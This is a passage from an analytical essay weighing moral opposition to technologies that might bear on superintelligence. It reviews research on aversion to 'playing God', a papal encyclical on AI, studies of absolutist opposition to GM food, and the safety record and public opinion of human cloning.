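The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a less flattering explanation of why people find the charge persuasive. In *Moral heuristics* (2005), he argued that people make many moral judgements with heuristics, simple rules of thumb that usually work but go wrong outside the circumstances that made them useful. Waytz and Young report that "Do not play God" is one of his examples. What counts as playing God varies between societies and over time. Sunstein suggested that secular people have their own version of the rule, "Do not tamper with nature".

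A rule against meddling with nature could spare people some of the regret that often follows when they interfere with a river or forest they don't understand. The same rule would also lead them to refuse a vaccine. On Sunstein's account, people who feel strongly that a technology is wrong may be following such a rule in a case where it isn't useful.

It is hard to show that a rule has misfired. We can show it for vaccines because we know how well they work, but we don't have that knowledge about superintelligence, so nobody can yet show that reluctance to build it is an error. The belief that new technologies usually turn out well is also a rule of thumb, and it too could misfire on a technology unlike earlier ones. Owen could add that a crude rule, such as his flat ban on sentencing machines, may still do better than case-by-case judgement.

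Someone like Daniel could also deny that he is using a rule of thumb at all. A rule of thumb is a shortcut to something else, such as welfare, and Sunstein needs a standard of that kind to call its results mistaken. Simons, who doesn't discuss Sunstein, argues that any standard we might use to dismiss our symbolic distinctions will itself depend on symbolic distinctions. This gives those distinctions only limited protection, because Simons concedes that we can use one to criticise another. A critic may reasonably say that keeping nature apart from culture matters less than the harm it does to people. So the disagreement between Sunstein and Daniel is partly about values, and psychology can't settle it. There is a similar dispute about the repugnance many people feel at human cloning.

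### Measuring the aversion

Waytz and Young carried out what they believe was the first systematic research on aversion to playing God. They began with 19 scientific procedures, including human cloning and genetic testing in pregnancy for desirable traits. One group of 82 Americans rated how far each procedure involved playing God, and another 82 rated how morally acceptable it was. The groups were separate so that participants couldn't adjust one answer to match the other. Procedures that the first group rated higher on playing God tended to seem less acceptable to the second, with a correlation of −0.50 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none).

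Squaring the correlation gives 0.25, so the playing-God ratings account for about a quarter of the variation in acceptability between procedures. But the estimate is very imprecise because it is based on only 19 procedures. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.06 to −0.78, or from almost no relationship to a very strong one. The correlation also can't show that people disapproved of procedures because they saw them as playing God, since procedures like cloning may also strike them as dangerous.

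In the next study, 365 people rated four practices on both scales. The correlations were −0.45 for genetically modified organisms, −0.43 for childhood vaccination, −0.25 for drones in warfare and −0.17 for technologies that contribute to global warming. Drones were the closest any of the studies came to AI, since participants read that they "operate autonomously to fire missiles on enemy targets". But a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the differences between people in their views of drones. Even that figure may be too high, because Waytz and Young defined playing God for these participants partly as interfering in matters beyond the "(appropriate) sphere of human influence". Anyone who already thought drones immoral would find it easy to agree that they were not appropriate.

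To compare people and not practices, Waytz and Young wrote a scale of seven statements, each of which participants rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree):

- It bothers me when humans try to take on God's role.
- Playing God is morally wrong.
- Control is sometimes best left to a higher power.
- Humans should be free to intervene in everything, even where God plays a role (scored in reverse).
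- Decisions about life and death are better left to God.
- A non-human authority should govern some areas of life.
- Some matters are beyond the sphere of human influence.

These statements are abridged. People who agreed with one tended to agree with the others, so the researchers averaged the answers. The last statement is odd because an atheist who thinks about the orbits of the planets could agree with it.

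People who scored higher wanted less public money for the National Science Foundation, which funds research in the United States. They did not want to cut funding for the other agencies listed, and they favoured more money for defence and prisons, so they were not simply hostile to government.

Waytz and Young then tested whether the aversion affected real donations. They gave 306 people 30 cents each to divide between two charities that fight vitamin A deficiency. The International Rice Research Institute produces golden rice, which is genetically modified to fight the deficiency. Helen Keller International uses a different method. The researchers told participants that golden rice was the better solution and that Nobel laureates endorsed it. People with more aversion to playing God still gave relatively less to the rice institute.

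This looks like Daniel's kind of objection, because the donors rejected the option they had just read was more effective. But they may not have believed what they read, and some may have known and liked the other charity. The effect was also small, with a standardised coefficient of −0.13, which corresponds to less than 2% of the variation in donations. It was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for politics, religiosity and belief in God together. A similar study of donations to stem-cell research also found a coefficient of −0.13, but that result depended on 11 people who had given unusually large amounts.

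In another experiment, the stated risk could not explain the disapproval. Waytz and Young described to 494 people an established scientific procedure with known risks and a new one that reduced those risks. Participants rated the new procedure as more like playing God (3.36 against 3.09 out of 7) and less morally acceptable (5.08 against 5.26). People judging only by the stated risks should have preferred the new one. However, the difference in acceptability was less than a fifth of a point, and participants on average found both procedures acceptable.

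They may also have been thinking of risks that the description left out. A new treatment can remove the known side effects of an old one but bring others that nobody has discovered yet. To test whether people were reacting to newness in general, Waytz and Young repeated the experiment with 903 people and asked half of them about two ways of sentencing drug offenders instead. The new scientific procedure was again less acceptable than the established one (4.98 against 5.21), but the new way of sentencing was more acceptable than the old (4.96 against 4.70). So people don't dislike novelty as such. The experiment can't rule out, though, that they sensibly expect more hidden dangers from a new way of altering human cells than from a new sentencing policy.

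In the last study, Waytz and Young asked people to write about a time they had played God, a time someone they knew had, or a time they had cooked a meal. Everyone then rated the 19 procedures from the first study. Those who had written about playing God found the procedures slightly more acceptable than those who had written about cooking (4.06 and 4.04 against 3.82), and it made no difference whether they had written about themselves or someone they knew. Waytz and Young suggest that remembering a case makes playing God seem less novel or risky. This fits Simons's advice to scientists to present new work as a continuation of something old. But if remembering a case makes the procedures seem less risky, then part of the aversion was about consequences.

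The researchers excluded anyone who said they couldn't think of an example, which left 217 and 208 people in the playing-God groups and 318 in the cooking group. People who can easily remember playing God may be more relaxed about it to begin with, although Waytz and Young found that the uneven numbers did not explain the result. Many of the examples were also far from science. One participant had decided as a child which garden bugs would live, and another said that running a small business felt a bit like playing God.

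Waytz and Young conclude that the aversion is distinct from religiosity, but their evidence is mixed. Religious people did not consistently score higher, and the link between aversion and disapproval of science usually held after accounting for religion. But accounting for religion weakened the link in the golden rice study, and several statements on the scale refer to God, which makes them hard for an atheist to agree with. Waytz and Young suggest that atheists may express the same aversion as a reluctance to tamper with nature. They also caution that the results may not extend to other religions. For instance, some scholars think that cloning troubles Hindus and Buddhists less because it fits with reincarnation.

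All the participants were Americans who took part online for small payments, and their average age was around 30 in most of the studies. Waytz and Young expect the aversion to influence opposition to robots and AI, but they didn't ask anyone about superintelligence or chatbots. They also acknowledge that people may condemn a practice first and accuse its makers of playing God afterwards, as Haidt's model predicts. The last study is some evidence against this, since a change in how people thought about playing God slightly changed their verdicts. The studies are evidence that many people have a mild aversion to playing God and that it goes with somewhat less approval of science, but they don't show that it would make anyone demand a ban.

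### The Pope and the Tower of Babel

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter on the Church's teaching, to AI. Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives its subject as safeguarding the human person in the time of AI, though one might expect the Catholic Church, more than any other institution, to accuse AI companies of playing God. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which criticised how employers treated industrial workers but did not object to factories themselves.

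Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) reported a warning in Leo's encyclical that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel. In the book of Genesis, people build a city and a tower with its top in the heavens, and God confuses their language and scatters them. Hopkins notes that preachers usually read the story as being about people who tried to make themselves like God through engineering. If Leo meant it that way, the encyclical would condemn building AI.

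Its readers have found a different lesson in it. Axios describes the danger as an achievement that "concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points". Harvard Divinity School (2026) describes a choice between Babel and the example of Nehemiah, who returned from exile to a ruined Jerusalem and gathered the community to rebuild it for everyone's benefit. Since both Nehemiah and the people of Babel were builders, the contrast between them concerns who does the building and for whom.

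The other warnings that commentators report are also about how people use AI. According to Boston College, Leo is concerned that people will substitute artificial relationships for human ones and will rely uncritically on AI as an "electronic seer". The second warning nearly reverses the usual charge that engineers are playing God, because it faults users for treating a machine as a kind of oracle. On these accounts, *Magnifica Humanitas* criticises how people hold and use power over AI but does not condemn making it.

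Some of this criticism is non-consequentialist. Turning people into data points could wrong them even if it made them healthier and richer, so Leo's defence of the human person would hold whatever the benefits. But changing who controls AI and what they do with it could satisfy someone who objects on these grounds, whereas Daniel wants nobody to build superintelligence at all. Boston College reports that Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was among those who joined Leo when he presented the encyclical at the Vatican on 25 May. Leo probably would not have presented it alongside Olah if he thought that building such systems was a sin in itself.

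## Genetically modified food: opposition tested against risk

Scientists know far more about the risks of genetically modified (GM) food than about those of superintelligence. GM food comes from organisms whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, often by inserting a gene from another species. People have eaten it since the 1990s, and for most of that time many others have wanted it banned.

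### What expert reviews concluded

The most thorough assessment is *Genetically Engineered Crops*, a 2016 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. According to Seed World's *The Bottom Line on Genetically Engineered Foods*, the report's committee spent two years reviewing 900 research publications and concluded that GM foods are safe to eat. It also compared North America, where people had eaten GM food for about two decades, with Western Europe, where they had eaten very little. If the food caused cancer or allergies, these should have become more common in North America than in Europe, but the committee found no such pattern.

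Other expert bodies agree. *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) quotes a 2012 statement by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) that every respected organisation to examine the evidence had found GM ingredients no riskier to eat than conventional ones. *Rationalizing the GMO Debate*, an article on the European controversy, cites a review that likewise found no greater risk to the environment.

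The National Academies committee left some questions open. A small or slow effect on health could have escaped notice, although the committee said this is true of any new food. It found no conclusive evidence that GM crops had damaged the environment, but it said that long-term environmental changes are hard to trace to a cause. Some weeds, however, had clearly evolved resistance to a weedkiller that farmers sprayed year after year on crops engineered to survive it. The committee also found little sign that GM crops had made American yields grow faster, so an American shopper could reasonably think, as Priya did, that there wasn't much benefit to set against even a small risk. Its findings cover the crops that farmers grew in 2016 and don't extend to future ones.

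So the experts' estimate of the risk is low for eating GM food and less certain for growing it.

### Public opinion and European law

The public is much more worried about GM food than scientists are. Scott and colleagues cite a 2015 Pew Research Center report in which 88% of AAAS members, but only 37% of the US public, thought GM food was safe to eat. The 51-point gap was the largest on any issue in the survey, including climate change and evolution. *When Beliefs Triumph Over Facts*, from Business at Leeds, reports that nearly half of Americans in Pew's 2018 poll thought GM food was worse for people's health.

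Opposition is stronger in Europe. Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, surveyed 636 Germans and found 76% against GM plants for human consumption. But their scale had no neutral answer, and about two-fifths of the opponents chose the mildest option, that they tended towards opposing it. Jauernig and colleagues also suggest that concern across the European Union has fallen, because 61% of people felt uneasy about GM food in one EU survey and only 27% named it as a main concern in 2019. These figures aren't directly comparable, since someone who feels uneasy about GM food may still be more concerned about pesticides.

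European law has mostly regulated plants according to how they were made. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited crops were subject to the same strict rules as older GM crops, although gene editing can change a plant's own DNA without adding anything from another species. According to Jauernig and colleagues, GM crops are almost absent from European fields, and Germany's national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, has said that the rules cannot be scientifically justified.

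Those rules are about to change. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament voted for a new law on gene editing and similar methods, which it announced in *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*. According to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, regulators will treat a plant like a conventional one once they have verified that it has only a few changes and that conventional breeding could have produced them. Plants with more extensive changes will still need a risk assessment and authorisation under the GM rules. The law will apply two years after it comes into force, so July 2028 at the earliest.

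In the terms of the vanillin example, European law is moving from judging a plant natural by its origin towards judging it natural by its content, but the move is incomplete. At Parliament's request, the law closes the easier route to plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides, even if a breeder could have produced the same plant. That exclusion is based on what the plants do on a farm. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, count the treatment of organic farming among the law's remaining limitations and point out that Europe still has no comparable route for gene-edited farm animals or microbes.

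Opponents of the new law raised concerns beyond safety. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused lawmakers of abolishing the "minimum rights" of consumers, breeders and the food sector. People who think they have a right to know how a breeder made their food could object even if scientists proved it safe.

### Counting the absolutists

In mid-2013, Scott, Inbar and Rozin surveyed Americans about genetic modification, using a sample that matched the US population in age, gender and income. Of the 803 people whose answers were consistent, 64% opposed it. Of those opponents, 71% (46% of all 803) were absolutists, meaning they would oppose it whatever its risks and benefits.

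The four survey statements were about genetically engineering "plants and animals", though, and did not mention food. Someone who is willing to eat GM maize but thinks it wrong to engineer a pig would count as an opponent. The 64% may therefore overstate opposition to GM crops, which are mostly what experts have assessed.

In a pilot study with 355 online workers, Scott and colleagues also tested whether arguments for GM food would reduce absolute opposition. Some participants rated ten arguments, including preventing blindness among the poor and helping to end world hunger, before answering the questions about absolutism, and others rated them afterwards. Absolute opposition was 29% among those who saw the arguments first and 35% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the study was too small to rule out an effect. If the two groups were about the same size,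 the true reduction could be as large as 16 percentage points.

Some journalists took the survey to mean that facts would hardly matter to opponents. Hicks (2016) disputed that reading in *No, psychologists haven't shown that GMO opponents don't care about evidence*. Refusing to weigh consequences is indeed different from ignoring evidence. Someone who objects only to moving genes between species has no interest in crop yields, but would want to know whether a particular tomato contains a fish gene.

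Scott and colleagues suspected that disgust explained much of the absolutism, as it may explain people's judgments about eating a dead pet dog. They described people eating GM tomatoes, apples, tuna and milk, and asked participants to rate their disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. Absolutists were also slightly more prone to disgust in general. Anger did not distinguish them from other opponents once the researchers controlled for disgust.

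Strong moral objections don't always go with disgust in this way. When the researchers asked about fishing that kills dolphins, 72% of participants were absolutists, and anger distinguished them from the other opponents. Food may simply invite disgust.

Half of the stories came in two versions. In one, Mary knows that her tomatoes are genetically modified, and in the other she doesn't. For three of the four foods, participants were more disgusted when the eater did not know, although the food was the same. Scott and colleagues suspect that people were reacting to a company they assumed had deceived the eater. If so, some of what the survey recorded as disgust was an objection to the deception.

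### Harm or disgust

In *No Absolutism Here*, Gray and Schein (2016) reanalysed the data and concluded that the supposed absolutists were not absolutists. They argue that people condemn GM food because they believe it does harm, and that it does not matter that scientists disagree, because people act on the harm they perceive. They looked for a pamphlet, book or website that condemned GM food while acknowledging its benefits, and found none.

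Gray and Schein also compared how well disgust and perceived risk predicted support for legal restrictions, such as a ban on all sales. The coefficient was 0.49 for perceived risk and 0.09 for disgust. Squaring these gives about 24% and 1% of the variation in people's answers, so they reported that perceived risk explained 24 times as much as disgust. Among the absolutists alone, they put the ratio at more than 30.

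In a published reply, the original researchers objected to the arithmetic. Squaring the coefficients gives each factor's share of the variation only if the factors are unrelated, and people who find GM food disgusting also tend to think it risky. The calculation assigns almost all of that overlap to risk. When the researchers used a method that divides the overlap, risk accounted for 30% of the variation and disgust for 8%. The claim of 24 or 30 times therefore looks badly exaggerated, but perceived risk still explained nearly four times as much of the variation as disgust did.

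Disgust better predicted which opponents would call for a ban no matter what. Gray and Schein accept this, but they think it shows only how people describe themselves, and people are often wrong about why they hold their views.

Scott and colleagues have more trouble explaining the absolutists' risk estimates. If absolutists disregard consequences, these estimates should have little to do with the restrictions they want. But the two were more strongly correlated among absolutists (0.56) than among other opponents (0.41). Scott and colleagues replied that Liu and Ditto had found the closest match between moral and factual beliefs among people with strong moral convictions, who have the most reason to adjust their factual beliefs to fit their moral ones. This is plausible, but the correlation alone can't show whether the belief in danger or the wish for a ban came first.

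The dispute is partly about what absolutism means. Gray and Schein ask whether child prostitution should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes because of the harm to children. The original researchers accept the example but note that, in research on sacred values, an absolutist can think a practice is harmful and need only believe that no benefit could make up for it.

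The survey question makes this confusion hard to avoid because it combines benefits and risks in one statement. Imagine a mother who believes that GM maize gives some children cancer. She would refuse it as firmly as anyone with a sacred value, because she thinks no saving on groceries could justify that harm. She agrees with the first half of the statement, "no matter how great the benefits", and may never have considered the second half, about minor risks. The survey would count her as an absolutist, although she would buy the maize if it turned out to be harmless.

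### Feeling sick and feeling uneasy

Some of the disgust people report may be fear. People also call a late train disgusting, so a survey answer doesn't show whether they feel sick to their stomach. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, asked 130 students about seven unpleasant events, such as stepping in dog mess or sitting next to someone with sores. The students rated how disgusting each event was in one session and rated more specific reactions, such as nausea, gagging and feeling "creeped out", in another session three weeks earlier or later. Three weeks after the second session, they gave their views on new technologies in a seemingly unrelated survey.

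Students who used the word "disgusting" more freely were somewhat more likely to want GM food restricted whatever its benefits and risks (a correlation of 0.25). But their tendency to feel sick was almost unrelated to this view (0.03). Feeling creeped out predicted it as well as using "disgusting" did (0.25), and students mostly took "creeped out" to mean nervousness about a possible threat. Royzman and colleagues concluded that the opposition reflects sensitivity to uncertain danger, which would fit Gray and Schein's view.

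The study was small and these correlations are weak. However, opposition to GM food correlated more strongly with scores on a moral purity questionnaire (0.35) than with feeling creeped out, so moral ideas may matter even if nausea does not.

Inbar and Scott (2018), in *People respond to GM food with disgust more than fear*, criticised the new measures and reported direct evidence that people feel more disgust than fear. Their critics suspected that people had chosen disgust because they had so few options. The critics asked 922 people how they felt about genetically engineering plants and animals for food, and randomly varied how people could answer. When the only choices were "angry" and "disgusted", 62% chose disgusted. With twelve choices, under 3% chose "grossed out". When people answered in their own words, fewer than 2% mentioned disgust and about 6% mentioned worry. Even among absolutists,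 just 4% wrote about disgust, while 60% wrote only about harm and risk.

This is good evidence that the earlier studies made disgust look more common than it is, but weaker evidence that disgust is absent. Only 14% of those who wrote freely mentioned any emotion, and people who feel nothing about a technology in the abstract may still be disgusted by a glass of GM milk.

### Whether opponents accept the premise

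If most absolutists are thinking about harm, they may have answered the survey without supposing, as instructed, that the risks are minor. Felix did the same when a pollster asked about sentencing machines. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* (Royzman, Cusimano and colleagues, 2019) reports five studies that tested this possibility. The researchers checked whether people who agreed with the statement about prohibition had understood it and could answer it as stated. Most failed at least one test. When the researchers explained the question more carefully and screened out people who could not give a valid answer, absolutism fell almost to zero.

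They also helped opponents imagine a world in which GM food was safe and useful, and most were then willing to welcome it there. This may also explain why Scott and colleagues had so little success with their ten arguments, which people were free to disbelieve.

The near-zero figure is probably too low. Tetlock and colleagues argued that refusing to compare a sacred value with other things can be part of the commitment, so someone with a real sacred value may refuse to imagine the trade. If researchers exclude everyone who cannot suppose that GM food is safe, they will remove confused people and people like Felix, but may also remove some of the absolutists they are looking for.

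The responses to the imagined world are more persuasive evidence, because opponents accepted a technology they had been against. But it is easy to welcome a technology in an elaborate thought experiment, and some people may have gone along with the researchers' story to be cooperative. Since most opponents accepted the technology but not all did, the result suggests that most object because of its consequences and that a minority may not.

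Jauernig and colleagues' German survey gives another reason to distrust the count of absolutists. They gave opponents three absolutist statements and supporters mirror images of them, including one that GM crops should be allowed no matter how great the risks or how small the benefits. Hardly anyone can hold that as a sacred value. Yet supporters agreed with 1.4 of their three statements on average, and mild supporters agreed with as many as strong supporters did. People often seem to agree with such statements to show which side they are on, or without reading them closely.

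Opponents agreed with an average of 2.3 of their three statements, so careless reading can't fully explain their answers. The difference between opponents and supporters remained when Jauernig and colleagues compared only people who felt equally strongly. Fewer opponents than supporters (67% against 79%) approved of diverting a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, a standard test of whether people judge by outcomes. Most German opponents of GM food are therefore willing to judge by outcomes in at least one case where doing so means killing someone. Opponents were also slightly less religious than supporters, so a belief that engineers are playing God is unlikely to explain much of the opposition in Germany.

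### Three countries and four messages

Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, defend the original interpretation with a survey of 1,599 people in nationally representative samples from France, Germany and the United States. Most opponents in all three countries gave the consequence-insensitive answer. The proportions match those in slides the same researchers presented in 2019, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, so the answers are probably at least seven years old. The slides also break down each full sample.

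| Country | Not opposed | Opposed, but not absolutely | Absolutely opposed | Absolutists as a share of opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 9% | 6% | 85% | 93.1% |
| Germany | 17% | 10% | 73% | 87.4% |
| United States | 35% | 12% | 53% | 81.3% |

Taken at face value, the French figures mean that 85% of the population would reject GM food however safe and beneficial it was, and only 6% oppose it the way people oppose most things they think too risky. That is possible, but we would also expect these figures if many people who agree with the statement mean only that they are against GM food.

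Inbar and colleagues have evidence that the answer means more than that. Opponents who gave it were more likely than other opponents to say that the amount of genetic engineering doesn't matter and that it would be wrong even in a country where everyone accepted it. They also considered the subject more important, were less willing to eat the food, and were more likely to support restrictions and campaign for them. The blog post *Repugnance and consequence-insensitivity (in connection to opposition to genetically-engineered food)* (2025) quotes two statements that the researchers added to look for outrage at taboo trade-offs, including "I am offended by the idea of putting a monetary price on allowing this".

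These differences show that absolutists take the matter more seriously than other opponents do, but they don't show why. A mother who thinks GM maize causes cancer would refuse to eat it, campaign against it, call it wrong in every country and be offended by talk of its price. These are all reasonable responses if she believes it is poisoning children.

The 2019 slides also report an experiment on changing absolutists' minds. A moral counter-argument changed the minds of 31%, compared with 18% for a message on naturalness, 15% for an assurance of safety and 9% for a message on playing God. Inbar and colleagues take this to mean that the opposition is moral and responds to moral arguments. But they presented the results as a single chart, without the wording of the messages or the number of people who received each one, so it is hard to know how reliable the differences are.

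Even if the results are reliable, distrust could explain them. An assurance of safety works only on people who trust its source, whereas anyone can judge a moral argument for themselves. The experiment also suggests that many absolutists hold their position less firmly than they say. Nearly a third of those who heard the moral argument dropped a position they had said no benefit could change, but more than two-thirds kept it after hearing the researchers' most effective message.

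### In which sense opposition outran the risk

Public opposition to eating GM food has been much stronger than experts' estimates of the risk justify. This is less clear for opposition to growing it, because experts are less certain about the long-term effects on the environment.

It is much harder to show that opponents went further than their own estimates of the risk would justify. Many of them think the food is dangerous, so a ban makes sense given what they believe. They may be badly informed. Jauernig and colleagues cite research in which the most extreme opponents thought they knew more about GM food than other people, but scored lower on a test of genetics. Being badly informed would make them mistaken, as Ruth might be, rather than principled, as Daniel is.

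The most direct test of the second claim comes from Scott and colleagues, who held constant people's ratings of the risks and benefits and their trust in institutions. Disgust still predicted slightly more opposition, which it would not have done if opposition followed entirely from those beliefs. Someone who was one standard deviation more disgusted wanted restrictions 0.14 standard deviations stricter, compared with 0.53 for perceived risk. Even this small effect may not be moral, because the researchers asked about only four risks, and disgust could reflect fears that those questions missed.

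In the same analysis, people who saw greater benefits did not want noticeably looser rules after the researchers accounted for perceived risk. Anyone weighing harms against benefits should care about both, so this suggests that many people were not making that trade-off. But they may have been following the precautionary principle, which Scott and colleagues mention as a possible ground for opposition. On this principle, people should not do something that might cause harm until they are nearly certain it is safe. Someone who follows it pays little attention to benefits while safety is in doubt, but would accept the food once the doubt was gone.

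People who think GM food is wrong may persuade themselves that it is also dangerous, so their risk estimates could still reflect moral conviction. The imagined world removes the danger, whatever led people to believe in it, and most opponents then accepted the food. The minority who still refused are the most likely to share Daniel's kind of objection.

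## Human cloning: safety, repugnance and prohibition

Most of the scientists who had assessed the risks of GM food disagreed with its opponents. Opponents of human cloning had much more scientific support, because most attempts to clone an animal end in a dead embryo and some in a dead newborn.

Reproductive cloning means making a child or animal that is genetically almost identical to an existing one. A scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg, which holds nearly all of the egg's DNA, with the nucleus of a body cell from the donor, the individual to be copied. If the egg develops into an embryo and a surrogate mother carries it to term, the newborn is a much younger twin of the donor. It grows up in different circumstances, so parents who cloned a dead child would not get that child back. In research cloning, scientists make embryos in the same way but keep them in the laboratory, often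 as a source of stem cells.

### What governments banned, and why

News of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, broke in February 1997. Within days President Clinton barred federal funding for attempts to clone people and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission ninety days to consider the ethics. Its members agreed that it was morally unacceptable "at this time" for anyone to try to create a child by cloning, because the technique was not safe. They recommended a legal ban for three to five years.

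The commission also discussed psychological harm to cloned children and the danger of treating people as objects, but left these for further national debate. Pat Mooney, of the campaign group now called ETC Group, complained that it had reduced the moral debate "solely to a question of safety for mother and embryo". In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, the bioethicist Leon Kass (1998) thought ethicists on public commissions focus on harms and benefits because they find that this is the only moral vocabulary everyone will accept. If he was right, the commission's stated ground shows what its eighteen members could agree on, and some of them may have had other reasons too.

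International bodies objected to cloning mainly on grounds of dignity. In November 1997 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration that describes reproductive cloning as contrary to human dignity. The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) cites that declaration and calls on governments to ban every kind of human cloning as "incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. Its preamble also raises safety, mentioning serious medical and psychological dangers. The 2005 declaration sets no date for reconsidering its position and doesn't define dignity. If cloning became safe, the commission's reason for a ban would disappear, but the General Assembly's main reason might remain.

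The UN adopted its declaration on human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, and the split was mostly over research rather than cloned babies. Associated Press' *U.N. Divided* (2005) reported that governments had argued from the beginning about whether to permit cloning for research, and settled for a text with no legal force because they couldn't agree on a treaty. Britain had banned the cloning of babies in 2001. It voted against the declaration because the text did not explicitly allow cloning for research, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*.

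Some scientists have given a different reason for the prohibition than the General Assembly did. First Things' *Sound and “Ethical” Fury Against Human Cloning Signifying Nothing* quotes the biologist Azim Surani, who accused a fertility doctor of ignoring a "universally-accepted ban" on human cloning. Surani said the ban was agreed because most cloned animal embryos are abnormal.

### The risk to a cloned child

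To produce Dolly, the Scottish team put new nuclei into 277 eggs and implanted 29 of the resulting embryos. One lamb was born alive, a success rate of 0.4% per egg or 3.4% per implanted embryo.

Most attempts to clone mammals still fail. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, put the live-birth rate at 1% to 3% for most mammals and 5% to 20% for cattle. Samiec (2024), in *Molecular Mechanisms of Somatic Cell Cloning and Other Assisted Reproductive Technologies*, reports that scientists have cloned 25 mammal species, but puts the success rate at no more than 5% of the eggs used.

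Monkeys are the best guide to what would happen if humans were cloned. The first successes, with cynomolgus monkeys, had live-birth rates of 2.5% and 1.5%. Liao and colleagues then tried to clone rhesus monkeys with much the same method. Of 96 surrogate mothers, 22 became pregnant and one gave birth, and the infant died within a day. The researchers found that the clones' placentas were abnormal. They therefore took the inner cells of cloned embryos, which form the body, and put them inside the outer layer of embryos made with sperm, which forms most of the placenta. This produced one healthy male, who was still alive more than two years later.

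| Attempt | Embryos implanted | Live births | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, 1996 | 29 (from 277 eggs) | 1 | Survived to adulthood |
| Rhesus monkeys, standard method | 484 | 1 | Died within a day |
| Rhesus monkeys, replaced outer layer | 11 (from 113 cloned embryos) | 1 | Healthy after two years |
| Angus cattle, 2025 | 33 | 2 | Both died within hours |

Most cloned embryos fail long before birth, so a low success rate does not necessarily mean a high risk to a child. The late failures are more worrying. In the cattle experiment described in *CD46 Gene Editing Confers Ex Vivo BVDV Resistance in Fibroblasts*, the calves that reached term weighed 98 to 122 pounds, when 70 to 90 is typical, and the cloned calves had defects of the skeleton, muscles and liver. A clinic could not reliably avoid this by choosing healthy-looking embryos. Khan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated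 Epigenetic Reprogramming of Donor Cells and Reconstructed Embryos*, explain that a cloned cattle embryo can look normal at an early stage and still fail during pregnancy, because the donor nucleus has kept some of the chemical settings of the body cell it came from. If human cloning had the same results as the standard method in rhesus monkeys, nearly a hundred women would receive embryos to produce one baby, who would die the next day.

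Kass concluded that nobody could ethically find out whether human cloning works, since the first attempts would be experiments on the children. Some philosophers reply that a child with defects has no complaint, because without cloning that child would not have existed. Kass thinks common sense is enough to reject this. We would blame a man who knowingly passed HIV to a child at conception, even though that child wouldn't otherwise have existed either. But Kass's conclusion is too strong if it means the safety objection could never be overcome. Years of healthy cloned monkeys would make a first human attempt much less reckless, and the commission hoped animal research would provide such evidence.

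### Public opinion since Dolly

Polls taken just after the news about Dolly found that 88% of Americans thought human cloning morally wrong. In Gallup's polls, which have asked about cloning almost every year since 2001, the share who call it morally acceptable was 7% in 2001, peaked at 16% in 2018 and was 9% in May 2026, when 86% called it morally wrong. Of the 20 behaviours in Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, extramarital affairs were the only one that fewer people found acceptable, and views on cloning hardly differed between political parties. Since 2001, Americans have become more accepting of most of the other behaviours.

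Opposition is strong elsewhere too, though less uniform. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Summary of Public Opinion Polls* lists a 2003 survey in which 93% of respondents in the European Union rejected reproductive cloning. In late 2002, 85% of Danes wanted governments to ban cloning, but only about half of Mexicans and Turks did.

Few opponents gave danger as their reason. Jones and Carroll, in *Americans Oppose Idea of Human Cloning*, report a Time/CNN poll from February 2001 that asked people why they thought cloning humans was a bad idea. About a third cited their religious beliefs, 22% said it interferes with individuality, 22% said people could use it for questionable purposes, and 14% said the technology was very dangerous. The worry about questionable purposes is also about consequences, and the worry about individuality may be too, if people were thinking of an unhappy child.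 So the poll suggests that medical risk wasn't opponents' main reason, but it doesn't show that most of them shared Daniel's kind of objection.

Religion may also have influenced opponents less than they said. In 2001, more than 80% of both religious and non-religious Americans opposed human cloning. But most people who said religion was not very important to them would have allowed animal cloning, compared with 22% of those who said it was very important. If religious belief were the main cause of opposition to human cloning, we would expect a similar gap there. Believers may have reached the same verdict as everyone else and then explained it in religious terms, as Haidt's account of moral reasoning would predict.

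Human cloning is therefore a poor example of opposition that went further than the experts' estimate of the risk justified. On the medical evidence, a ban was sensible in 1997 and still is. But many opponents do seem to have objected more strongly than their own view of the medical danger would support. Roughly the reverse was true of GM food, where opposition went further than the experts' estimate justified but was more in line with the opponents' own view of the danger.

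The obvious test is to ask people whether they would still object if cloning were safe, but none of the questions about cloned babies in the Center for Genetics and Society's collection plainly does this. The Time/CNN poll came fairly close by asking Americans which benefits would justify making a clone. Only 21% said it would be justified to save the life of the person being cloned, 20% to help infertile couples, and 10% to replace a child who had died. But the question did not mention risk, so some who said no may have been thinking of deformed babies.

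In a 2005 YouGov survey, 30% of people in the UK said they would never allow human cloning, and another 30% said they would not allow it in the foreseeable future. Another 20% would allow it for infertile couples, and 10% would simply make it legal. Half of the opponents therefore did not rule out cloning permanently, although they may have been waiting for something other than better safety.

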